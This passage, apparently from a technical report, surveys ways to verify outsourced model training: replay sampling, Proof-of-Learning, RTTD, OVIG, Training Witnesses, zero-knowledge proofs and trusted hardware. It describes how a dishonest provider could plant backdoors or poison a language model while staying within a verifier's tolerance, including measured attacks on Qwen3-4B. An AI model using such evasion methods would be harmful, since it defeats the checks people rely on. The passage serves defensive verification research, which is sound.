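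Both methods are meant for models that are accurate on most inputs but wrong on a few that an attacker has chosen. Neither can make up for training that the provider skipped. If the firm received a model after 6,000 of 10,000 updates, removing a backdoor would not perform the remaining 4,000 or reveal that they were missing.

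## Re-running parts of the training

A provider that skips 4,000 of the 10,000 updates may leave no sign of it in the finished model, but it would have trouble producing a consistent record of the run. Each update's result follows from its inputs, so anyone who has the inputs can repeat the calculation and compare results, a method researchers call replay. Repeating every update would take as much computation as the training itself, so a verifier usually repeats only a random sample.

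For the firm's job, the common scheme works like this:

1. The firm fixes everything the updates depend on, including the starting model, the data and its order, the seed and the settings.
2. The provider trains the model, saves the weights and the optimiser state every 100 updates, and commits to all of these checkpoints.
3. A random draw then selects some of the 100 intervals between checkpoints.
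4. The provider hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each selected interval. A verifier loads the first one, runs the 100 declared updates and compares the result with the second.

The protocol of Su and colleagues also requires each interval to start where the previous one ended, the first checkpoint to match the agreed starting model, and the last to match the delivered weights. Otherwise, the provider could commit to an honest run and deliver a different model.

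An interval can pass when replayed even if an earlier one was manipulated. If the provider plants a backdoor in interval 40 and then trains honestly, intervals 41 to 100 follow correctly from a corrupted starting point. The verifier has to replay interval 40 to find the manipulation.

### How much to replay

Suppose the provider falsified k of the 100 intervals and the verifier replays q of them. The chance that the verifier misses every falsified interval is

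C(100 − k, q) / C(100, q)

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. The top line counts the selections that contain only honest intervals, and the bottom line counts all possible selections.

| Falsified intervals | Chance of missing them all with 5 replays | With 20 replays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 32% |
| 10 | 58% | 10% |
| 20 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 7% | Less than 0.001% |

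Sampling works well against a provider that wants to save money. A provider that stopped after 6,000 updates and invented the rest would have falsified 40 intervals, and five replays would probably catch it. One that skipped a tenth of every batch would have falsified all 100. But if the provider needs only one interval to plant a backdoor, the chance of catching it is the share of intervals replayed, so the firm would have to pay for 95 replays to be 95% sure of catching it.

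The firm should probably replay the final interval every time. Jia and colleagues point out that a model may forget a backdoor during later training, so an attacker would prefer to plant it near the end. They rely on the provider not knowing how long the run will be, but this provider knows because the firm ordered 10,000 updates.

Twenty replays add 2,000 updates, a fifth of the original work. The checkpoints also take up space. If the firm trained all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model with AdamW and 32-bit numbers, each checkpoint would take about 96 gigabytes, and 100 of them would take nearly 10 terabytes.

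### Why honest results differ

Replay is complicated because even an honest repetition often gives a different result on real hardware. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

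Accelerators add up many numbers in parallel. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that different chips divide this work differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. They compared training on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software version, the same seed and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged.

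Because of this numerical drift, a verifier can't just compare hashes, which would differ after the smallest rounding error. The verifier has to remove the drift or accept any result within a tolerance.

A dishonest provider can make changes that fall within a verifier's tolerance. Verifiers often reduce the comparison to one distance by squaring the difference in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The distance is 1 if a million weights each differ by 0.001, but also if a single weight differs by 1 and all the others agree. The first pattern looks like drift and the second like tampering, but a verifier who tolerates a distance of 1 accepts both. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), a paper on making models forget data, makes the same general point that several different checkpoints can fall within one threshold.

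### Proof-of-Learning and its attackers

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential early method that used replay with such a tolerance. The method was designed to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to check the work of untrusted machines in a shared training run. Hengrui Jia later led the work on replicated training discussed below.

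The trainer logs checkpoints, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, they have to fit the claimed distribution, and if they come from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof. For each pass over the data, the verifier then re-runs the intervals between checkpoints where the weights changed most, and accepts the results if they are within a distance δ of the logged checkpoints.

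Jia, Yaghini and colleagues chose the intervals with the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who invents a history may need big jumps to connect its parts. This makes sense in an ownership dispute, where the forger has the finished model but no real history. It helps less against a provider that trained honestly most of the time, because the provider can work out which intervals the verifier will choose and put a small manipulation in a different one.

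According to the original analysis, forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Srivastava and colleagues cite several later studies that contradict this, including work on attacks that exploit the allowance for drift. The 2022 critique *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* explains that the verifier must set δ above the error in an honest replay but far below the distance between two training runs with different randomness.

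Su and colleagues measured how much an attacker can do within a tolerance of this kind. Their attack adds a second gradient to change chosen answers, and they kept it just weak enough to pass the distance check. The table gives the share of those answers it changed.

| Updates per interval | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
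| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Honest drift builds up over longer intervals, so the verifier has to allow a larger distance, which gives the attacker more to exploit. Su and colleagues chose how to set the tolerance when comparing Proof-of-Learning with their own system, so a more careful verifier might do better. Still, the results for ResNet-152 are bad even when the verifier checks single updates.

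### Exact replay and disputes

Srivastava and colleagues try to remove the drift instead. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate step, such as a layer of the model. Differences between chips' results first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually erases them.

Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers, and the trainer's chip gives 2.4999 while the auditor's gives 2.5001. The trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

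However, the auditor would create new errors by copying every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who gets 2.9999 and also rounds down ends up with 2. The trainer therefore records the rounding direction only when its result is not too close to the rounded value.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on all three types of chip. They tested it on ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and GPT-2, which has 117 million. The firm's model is probably much larger, and the log of rounding decisions grows with the amount of calculation.

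Once honest runs give identical weights, hashes are enough to settle a dispute. An auditor repeats the whole run, builds a Merkle tree of checkpoints, and compares its top hash with the provider's. If the hashes differ, the parties move down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 100 checkpoints spaced 100 updates apart, this takes about seven comparisons, and a judge then repeats only the 100 updates leading to that checkpoint to see who is right. If both parties hashed the weights after every update, about 14 comparisons would narrow the dispute to one update.

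Computer scientists call this kind of arrangement refereed delegation. In principle, the search could continue inside the disputed update until the judge had to repeat only one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The procedure also protects the provider, because an auditor can't just claim that the training was wrong. If the provider refuses to reveal a hash in time, it fails the audit.

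The main drawback is that the auditor has to repeat all the training before the search can begin. Srivastava and colleagues expect the client to request this only after noticing something suspicious. That would keep the average amount of extra computation low, but the client might never notice a well-hidden backdoor and so never request an audit.

### Sending the same work to several clouds

A customer without its own hardware could ask competing providers to check one another. Jia and colleagues call their version RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect). One provider trains the whole model in short stretches and returns a checkpoint after each. The customer has other providers repeat some of these stretches with the same starting weights and instructions.

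The client then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Honestly trained models should be close together, because they differ only through randomness and drift. Models with different backdoors should be further from the honestly trained ones and from one another. The client looks for the tightest group of distances and uses a statistical test to decide whether the main provider's model belongs with the honestly trained ones, without having to guess what a backdoor looks like.

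RTTD normally compares how the models behave, using a measure called Zest. The software hides different parts of some reference inputs and records how each model's answers change. Comparing the weights directly would take less computation, but a dishonest provider could lower the learning rate to keep its weights close to those from honest training.

In the main experiments, eight of 16 providers were honest and each of the others planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs, RTTD classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. It identified all 120 malicious providers but misclassified one honest provider as malicious. The abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but in the detailed results that share is 100%.

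These were mostly small image classifiers. In a smaller test with the text classifier BERT, RTTD also classified all five providers correctly. But Zest works only for models that choose from a list of classes, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable measure for models that generate text. The firm would need such a measure before it could use RTTD.

The extra computation rises quickly with the number of providers. Replaying 20 of the firm's intervals on one other machine would add 2,000 updates. The standard test needs about six honest providers to be more than 95% accurate, so the firm might hire eight in total. Seven of them would repeat the 2,000 updates, adding 14,000 updates to a run of 10,000. The chance of catching a manipulation in a single interval would still be only 20%.

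Jia and colleagues also tried and failed to defeat their own method by training backdoored models to imitate clean ones on Zest's reference inputs. Su and colleagues had more success with their gradient attack on Qwen3-4B, which changed 64% of the targeted answers while staying within an RTTD-style limit. However, they had adapted the check to a language model themselves, and its inventors say Zest does not apply to language models. We can learn little from this about how RTTD performs on images, but it is another reason for the firm not to use Zest.

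### Comparing gradients

Su and colleagues accept that honest results differ, but try to set a much tighter tolerance by first measuring those differences. Before the provider starts, someone trains the model honestly for a few intervals and replays them on several types of chip. Their system, OVIG, compares the gradients at the end of each interval and records the largest difference for each trainable weight.

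OVIG then turns these differences into a series of limits. Suppose that, after adding a safety margin, the limits require at least half of the differences to be no larger than 1 unit, 98% to be no larger than 5, and all of them to be no larger than 10. If a provider pushed 3% of the differences up to 8, the average would barely change, so a check based on a single distance could miss the manipulation. The update would still break the 98% limit, because only 2% of the differences may exceed 5. Su and colleagues compare gradients because operations that limit or rescale an update can make a manipulation harder to see in the weights.

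The provider trains the model, saves the checkpoints and posts its commitments to a blockchain, a public record that it can't alter. Each member of an auditing committee then replays the randomly selected training intervals. Using the same batch, they compute one gradient from their own final weights and another from the provider's, then vote on whether the differences are within the limits.

In tests, OVIG rejected every interval in which the provider had taken one of the three shortcuts described earlier or altered the inputs. Even in the weakest case, the differences were typically about 700 times the limit. Su and colleagues then tested a provider that knew the limits and stayed within them. Its attack on Qwen3-4B changed none of the targeted answers, compared with 86% when nobody was checking.

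The reported attack success rate of 0% applies only to intervals that the committee replays. To estimate the added computation, Su and colleagues modelled a run of a million updates divided into 500 intervals, of which a committee of five replayed 25. Checking added 14.3% to the total, not counting the initial measurements. With only 5% of intervals replayed, an attack confined to one interval would go undetected 95% of the time.

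Honest providers can also fail an audit. When Su and colleagues set the limits on one dataset and used them on another, OVIG rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At a rate of 1.1%, an honest provider would fail about one in five audits of 20 replays, if the replays were independent. When they instead changed the input length or the layers being trained, OVIG rejected at most 0.1% of honest intervals, or about one failed audit in 50. The firm should therefore set the limits on its own data.

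### Keeping a record of every update

Liu and Sharma move the replay to the trainer's own machines. Their system, Training Witnesses, runs a small program next to the training software. The program produces a signed record of every update, and each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace a record without breaking the chain.

The program records short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after each update, along with a fingerprint of the batch. After the trainer has committed to the result, a random draw based on these records decides whether to replay the update, usually with a probability of 1%. The verifier later checks the chain of records without having to repeat the training.

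Hashing all the weights after every update would take too long, so the program first makes a smaller summary called a sketch. Suppose one row of the model has the weights 0.50 and 0.30, and the program multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is the sum, 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54. Changing only one weight would change the sketch. A cheat would have to alter both to hide the change, for instance to 0.54 and 0.27, which give the same sketch.

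A real sketch keeps several such sums for each row. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves all of them the same must alter more weights in that row than there are sums. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and its guarantee is weak in the worst case. A replay compares the sketch and the full optimiser state, but directly compares only one randomly chosen weight. If a cheat found a change that the sketch missed and that altered one weight in a million, checking that single weight would almost always miss it too.

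The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights while keeping its sketch the same, and the check caught every altered model they report. They also detected nearly all insertions, replacements and deletions of training text at the scale of known poisoning attacks.

These data changes were spread evenly over the run, so the random draw had many chances to find one. With a 1% replay rate, the chance that every invalid update escapes is less than 1% for 500 updates, 37% for 100 and 99% for one. A provider could therefore try to pack its poisoned documents into a few batches, though the poisoning might then work less well.

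Training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer with the recorder and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma measured this on chips that spend part of their time exchanging data, and the recorder did some of its work during those pauses. The slowdown could be larger on a setup with fewer pauses.

### What the firm still has to trust

| Method | Who repeats the updates | What the firm still has to trust |
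|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | An auditor | At least one honest auditor and an honest judge |
| RTTD (Jia and colleagues) | Other cloud providers | That enough providers are honest, that the dishonest ones don't cooperate, and that none leaks the data |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | A committee | An honest majority, honest initial measurements, an unpredictable draw and a provider that responds to money |
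| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | A program on the provider's machines | That the provider can't alter, copy or imitate the program |

RTTD can still work when some dishonest providers cooperate. Jia and colleagues gave the same task five times to each of three providers, one of which returned five copies of the same backdoored model. They still caught the backdoored model because the honest models outnumbered its copies. If there were as many cooperating dishonest providers as honest ones, RTTD could make many mistakes. A provider that received a copied task could also warn the main provider that the firm was checking that part of the training.

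OVIG needs at least three honest members on a committee of five. Attacks on the optimiser state are out of scope. The protocol compares the provider's optimiser state with the replayed one, but Su and colleagues did not test whether this comparison would stop a deliberate attack. The committee also sees the firm's data.

In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage as an ordinary user would. This assumption is harder to accept when the trainer is a compute provider, which also controls the operating system and the hardware. The fast prototype protects its recording program by obfuscation, which means scrambling the code so that people can't easily understand or modify it, but a provider can study the program for as long as it likes. The formal proofs assume a stronger safeguard, a cryptographic proof that the program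 ran correctly, which the prototype doesn't include.

Each of the three recent systems was tested by its own developers. This is normal for new research, but developers may overlook attacks that an outsider would try.

A perfect replay, like bitwise integrity, does not protect against poison in the firm's own documents. It would also reproduce a second training loss that an attacker had added to a software library used by both the provider and the verifier.

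### Deposits and penalties

Since sampling always leaves some chance that a cheating provider avoids detection, Su and colleagues require the provider to put down a deposit. The provider gets it back if every replayed interval passes. If any interval fails, the penalty comes out of the deposit.

The earlier condition for when cheating pays ignored false alarms. With them included, cheating is unprofitable if the penalty L satisfies

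L > (C + (1 − p)V) / (p − a) − R

where a is the chance that an honest provider fails the audit. As before, R is the fee, C the cost saved, V the value of a successful attack and p the chance of detection. A higher a weakens the deterrent, because a provider that may lose its money anyway has less reason to be honest.

Suppose the firm pays $15,000, replays 20 of the 100 intervals, and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A provider that stops after 6,000 updates will almost certainly lose the fee, so the firm doesn't need a deposit to deter it. But if a backdoor is worth $100,000 to the provider and takes five intervals to plant, the penalty has to exceed about $32,000 to deter it. If the backdoor takes only one interval, the penalty has to exceed about $395,000, and few providers would deposit that much for a $15,000 job.

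Su and colleagues calculate much smaller deposits for their modelled run, which they priced using a single consumer graphics card. The required deposit was about $2,436 when the committee replayed 1% of the intervals, $493 at 5% and $181 at 15%.

To set a deposit, the firm has to estimate what an attack would be worth, and it may not know who would want to attack. An honest provider could also lose its deposit because a chip silently miscalculated, since a failed replay doesn't show why the results differ. A government that wants a backdoor for political reasons might be willing to pay the penalty, and an employee bribed to plant one would be risking the company's money.

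## Cryptographic proofs of training

A committee that replays part of a run has to see the firm's data, and a random sample can miss the one interval in which the provider planted a backdoor. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both problems but requires much more computation. The provider produces a file that proves that committed weights result from running a declared algorithm on committed data. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the data, and the check covers every update.

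For the firm's run, the proof would show that the provider knows batches and optimiser states that match the commitments and satisfy the update formula at each of the 10,000 steps. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, a system for proving the fine-tuning of language models, list three properties that a proof system needs:

- Completeness: a provider that trained as declared can convince an honest verifier.
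- Soundness: a provider cannot get a false claim about the training accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

A zero-knowledge proof of training hides the data from whoever checks the proof. The provider still sees all the data because it needs it to train the model and generate the proof. The firm already owns the data and receives the weights, so it doesn't need zero knowledge when it checks the proof itself. Zero knowledge would matter if the firm had to show a regulator that it had trained only on certain documents, without handing them over.

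### From one update to the whole run

The provider starts by rewriting an update as equations between whole numbers. Proof systems calculate in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime, which has no decimals. The software therefore multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 1,000, the single weight of 0.50 becomes 500, the learning rate of 0.1 becomes 100, the gradient of 0.2 becomes 200, and the new weight of 0.48 becomes 480. The update is correct if

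1,000 × (500 − 480) = 100 × 200

Both sides are 20,000. If the provider claimed a new weight of 490, the left side would be only 10,000.

Some functions, such as the softmax that turns a model's scores into probabilities, don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in a public table of all permitted pairs. zkLoRA splits every softmax input into five digits to keep each table to 65,536 entries.

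Checking every equation separately would be as much work as repeating the training. Most of the calculation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, though, and each number in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. They are the values of

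f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The firm checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17.
2. The firm picks a random x, say 4, so f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) should be 12. The provider sends f(4, y) = −1 + 14y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are −1 and 13, which do add up to 12.
3. The firm picks a random y, say 3, for which the last formula gives 41. The provider opens its commitment to prove that f(4, 3) is 41.

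A provider that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different line in step 1, such as 8 + 2x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim, here 16 instead of 12. It would have to keep lying until a check against the commitment exposed it. zkLoRA draws the random numbers from a field of about 2²⁵⁴ values, so a provider is very unlikely to get away with cheating by luck. The protocol saves no work with four numbers, but a sum of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds. The firm doesn't have to be online, because the provider can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far.

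To link the updates, each proof includes hashes of the state before and after its update, and the "after" hash must match the "before" hash in the next proof. Some systems then fold the proofs in pairs. Each new proof shows that two earlier ones are valid and that their hashes match where the updates meet. After 14 rounds of folding, a single proof covers all 10,000 updates. The firm checks it against the hashes of the starting model, the dataset, the settings and the weights it downloaded.

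### Why training is harder to prove than inference

A proof of inference can cover a single pass through the model. A training update also includes the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and the optimiser's step. The provider has to prove thousands of updates and can't leave any out, because each one starts from the result of the last.

A proof of training has to account for every intermediate value. Liao and colleagues report that proving one update of a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The update used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. The work fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled the layers one at a time. Non-linear functions also take more work to prove in training than in inference, because the backward pass needs their derivatives.

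Rounding is a bigger problem in training because errors carry over from one update to the next. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) recommends 12 to 16 binary digits after the point, and up to 20 for larger models. With 12 digits, the smallest step is about 0.00024, so small updates can be lost to rounding, as they can in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Measured costs

The first practical proofs of training, by Garg and colleagues in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple method of classification. According to Srivastava and colleagues, training and proving one pass over 262,144 examples took 72 seconds and produced a 350-megabyte proof. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) re-ran the system on their own hardware and reported 600 seconds, plus about an hour for the commitments.

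Kaizen (2024) proved updates of a neural network with about 10 million weights, a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11. Liang and colleagues quote its proving time as 882 seconds per update. zkDL (2023) reports less than one second per update for a network of the same size, using a method that compresses the proof across examples, layers and updates. The two networks have different designs, so this is only a rough comparison.

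| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023), re-run by Liang and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 weights | 600 s | 350 MB | 30 s |
| *zkDL* | 8 layers, 10 million weights | Under 1 s per update | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Kaizen (2024) | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million weights | 882 s per update | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
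| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights, LoRA | 122–249 s per update | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model, LoRA | 17–31 s per update | 4–6 MB for the whole run | Under 0.2 s for the whole run |

Liao and colleagues' times are for updates on a single training example and exclude the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured the system again in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token text, proving one update took 253 seconds and checking it took 40. Liao and colleagues had reported that checking took about 2 seconds for a model of that size. Wang worked on both papers, so the new measurements are not an independent test.

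At 253 seconds per update, proving the firm's 10,000 updates would take about 29 days on one Nvidia A100 chip. This estimate extrapolates from a single update and assumes that each update uses only one text. With 16 texts per update, and proving time rising in proportion, it would take about 15 months. The provider could spread the work over many chips, but the firm would presumably pay for them. Xia and colleagues say that proving with this system usually takes about 1,000 times as long as training, so the 29 days of proving would follow about 42 minutes of training. For this particular setup they measured a ratio of 11,100, which would mean only about 4 minutes of training.

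Shorter texts would take less time. At 512 tokens, the same model needed 76 seconds per update, or about nine days for the whole run. Part of the time is fixed, because proving facts about the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length.

Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical, so they chose replay. Xia and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the provider commits to its intermediate states during training and later proves only a random sample of updates. If the firm asked for proofs of 20 of its 100 intervals, the proving time would fall from 29 days to about six. No auditor would have to see the data, but a backdoor planted in one interval would be as likely to escape detection as with replay.

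Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving the trained model's test score instead. In zkLLMPoT, an auditor chooses a measure of performance, the trainer commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. The trainer proves the committed model's score on those texts. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, this took 41 to 59 seconds, regardless of how long the training had taken. These times are sums of separately measured operations.

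A customer who never receives the weights could use such a proof to check that the provider had not tuned the model to a known test. The firm has the weights and can run the test itself. A good score also doesn't show how many updates the provider ran or whether the model has a backdoor.

### Binding the proof to data and rules

Akgül and colleagues designed Verifiable Fine-Tuning to prove both that the trainer did the calculation correctly and which data it was allowed to use. Before training, the trainer builds a Merkle tree in which each entry combines a training example with its source, its licence and a record of how it was prepared. A separate manifest fixes the eligibility rules, the sampling method, the optimiser's settings and the permitted rounding errors. The proof refers to hashes of the tree and the manifest. If the firm built the tree itself before uploading its documents, the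 provider could not add other documents without invalidating the proof.

The manifest also determines how the software draws batches. With public sampling, anyone who knows the seed can work out which examples belong in each update. With private sampling, the trainer keeps the selection secret and proves only that every example came from the committed dataset. The proof can also enforce quotas. For example, if the firm allows at most 2,000 French letters in each pass over the data, the proof fails if the provider uses more.

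The system covers AdamW, including its optimiser state, so it rules out tampering with that state that some replay methods don't test for. zkLoRA's proof of the weight update uses only matrix additions and multiplications, which suggests a simpler optimiser than AdamW.

In tests on instructions in English and in a bilingual mixture, proving each update took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with texts of 2,048 tokens. The fixed-point model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2% to 3% higher than an ordinary model's, while two scores that compare a model's answers with reference texts differed by at most 0.2 points. Akgül and colleagues found no violations of the quotas and no measurable leak of the private selections.

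Xia and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today, but the evidence is incomplete. They list the model's size as not reported, so it is unclear whether the 8- to 15-fold speedup over zkLoRA comes from the system itself or from using a smaller model. The proof also accepts results within a small tolerance to allow for rounding and approximated functions. A provider could try to hide a manipulation within this tolerance, as Su and colleagues did with the tolerance in replay. However, the proof limits the error in every value, which leaves less room for manipulation than replay's limit on one overall distance.

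### Training on encrypted data

The firm might care more about keeping its documents secret from the provider than about getting a proof of training. Fully homomorphic encryption can keep them secret by letting the provider calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *SILENZIO* (Sander and Eisenbarth, 2025) uses it to train multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. The client encrypts its data and the starting weights and sends them to the provider, which trains the network and returns encrypted weights for the client to decrypt.

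Encrypted arithmetic is very slow, especially with large numbers, so SILENZIO never works with more than 8 bits at a time. It represents a larger number by its remainders after division by several small numbers. For instance, 99 leaves remainders of 4, 1 and 3 when divided by 5, 7 and 8, and 20 leaves 0, 6 and 4. Adding each pair and taking remainders again gives 4, 0 and 7, which are the remainders of 119. These three divisors can distinguish 280 numbers. Sander and Eisenbarth report accuracy similar to that of ordinary 32-bit training, but their networks are far simpler than the firm's language model.

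SILENZIO assumes that the provider is honest but curious. It gives the client secrecy but not integrity, because it cannot detect departures from the protocol. A provider that stopped after 6,000 of 10,000 updates could return the encrypted weights as if it had finished. To get both secrecy and integrity, a client would need a proof that the encrypted calculation was done correctly, which would presumably add the overhead of proving to that of encryption.

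The secrecy also depends on a condition that would rule out the firm's plan to have the model answer its customers. Sander and Eisenbarth warn that the client should not share the decrypted model or its answers with third parties, because doing so could reveal the secret key.

### What no proof covers

A valid proof, like a perfect replay, does not show whether the committed data was clean. The entries for source and licence in Verifiable Fine-Tuning are only as reliable as the person who wrote them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes a similar point about programs that fetch data from the web. Cryptography can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

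A proof also does not show that the declared algorithm was sensible. The firm could declare a learning rate that ruins the model, or a script that calls a compromised software library. The firm should also choose the random seed, because the provider could otherwise try many seeds and keep one that puts the batches in a harmful order.

The software that writes and checks the proofs can also have bugs. Xia and colleagues worked with a revised public version of zkLLM, a system for proving inference, whose code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so proofs still passed when only the weights had changed. The mathematical soundness of a proof system does not protect against such a mistake, so the firm would need someone it trusts to check the code.

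## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Proving all 10,000 of the firm's updates could take weeks, and trusted hardware avoids this work. The provider runs ordinary training software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The firm checks a signed report on the software loaded there before sending any data. It relies on the chip's design and the company that made it instead of a mathematical proof.

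Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect a single program in an enclave. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Several virtual machines can share one server, and the provider manages them with software called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can start and stop a protected virtual machine but should not be able to read the data inside it. Nvidia added a matching protected mode to its accelerators with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

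### Starting an attested training job

Nvidia has published few details of how this mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced them together from patents, driver code and experiments on a server with AMD processors. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe the corresponding steps on an Intel processor. On an Intel server with one H100, the firm's job could start like this:

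1. The firm prepares a disk image with an operating system, the Nvidia driver and its training script, but no documents or weights. The provider's hypervisor loads the image into a confidential virtual machine.
2. The processor gives the virtual machine its own temporary key and encrypts whatever it writes to memory. It also measures the machine, which means that it hashes the software loaded at the start.
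3. The GPU (the accelerator) checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware and starts it. The driver inside the virtual machine then agrees on a secret with the GPU, and the two derive 44 separate keys from it to protect the traffic between them.
4. The GPU signs a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. A program inside the virtual machine compares them with reference values from Nvidia.
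5. The firm sends a random number. The server returns a signed statement, called a quote, that covers this number, the measurement of the virtual machine and the GPU's report. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old quote.
6. The firm checks the signatures against Intel's and Nvidia's root certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If everything matches, it sends its documents and weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

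The GPU's signature depends on a secret that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture. A chain of five certificates links the signature to Nvidia's root certificate. The checking program uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an Nvidia service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

On Intel hardware, a small enclave on the same server signs the quote. The provider's staff should not be able to read the enclave's signing key, even though the provider owns the server. If they could read it, they could sign a quote for a virtual machine that doesn't exist.

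### What the H100 protects

| Where the data is | Protection | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | Encryption with a key unique to the virtual machine | Physical attacks on the memory |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encryption before the data enters a shared buffer | Some control information and the timing of transfers |
| GPU memory | A hardware firewall that keeps the host out | The data is unencrypted, so the design relies on the chip's packaging against probing |
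| Links between GPUs | Not covered by tests on a single GPU | Depends on the machine and its configuration |

Data in GPU memory has to be unencrypted because the chip calculates with it, so a firewall blocks the host from reading it. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read the whole 16-megabyte region through which a host normally controls the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned other values. Nvidia has not documented what most of these fields do, so outsiders can't tell whether the exposure matters.

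The link between processor and GPU had clearer weaknesses. When the driver sends the GPU a management command, it encrypts the content but leaves most of the accompanying control information readable. A malicious host could change this information to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which Gu and colleagues say may partly undermine the integrity of the computation. The duration of large memory transfers also revealed something about their size. Gu and colleagues could not assess the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running calculations on its GPUs, because important parts of its software are closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

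Their server had eight H100s, but its confidential mode did not support using several together, so they tested one. The firm would need several, because the weights and optimiser state of the eight-billion-parameter model in the earlier storage example would take about 96 gigabytes, and each of these H100s has 80. The GPUs would have to exchange gradients or intermediate results during every update.

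Chantasantitam and colleagues say Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation also supports attestation, but they too ran their experiments on one H100. Neither set of tests shows how well Blackwell or the links between GPUs resist a malicious host. Before ordering a larger run, the firm should find out whether the confidential mode covers every link on the machines it will get.

### What a valid report leaves open

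Attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded. Like a replay or a cryptographic proof, it does not show that this software or the training data is safe.

Part of the measured software may come from the provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, compares the large clouds. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines and signs the expected hashes, but it does not publish the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the same file to check what went into it.

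On Microsoft's Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft software underneath the customer's operating system, and that layer handles the measurements of everything above it. Microsoft has released the layer's source code, but a customer can't confirm that the running version matches it. In both clouds, the firm would have to trust provider software inside the protected area. Amazon's Nitro produces a simpler signed report but doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

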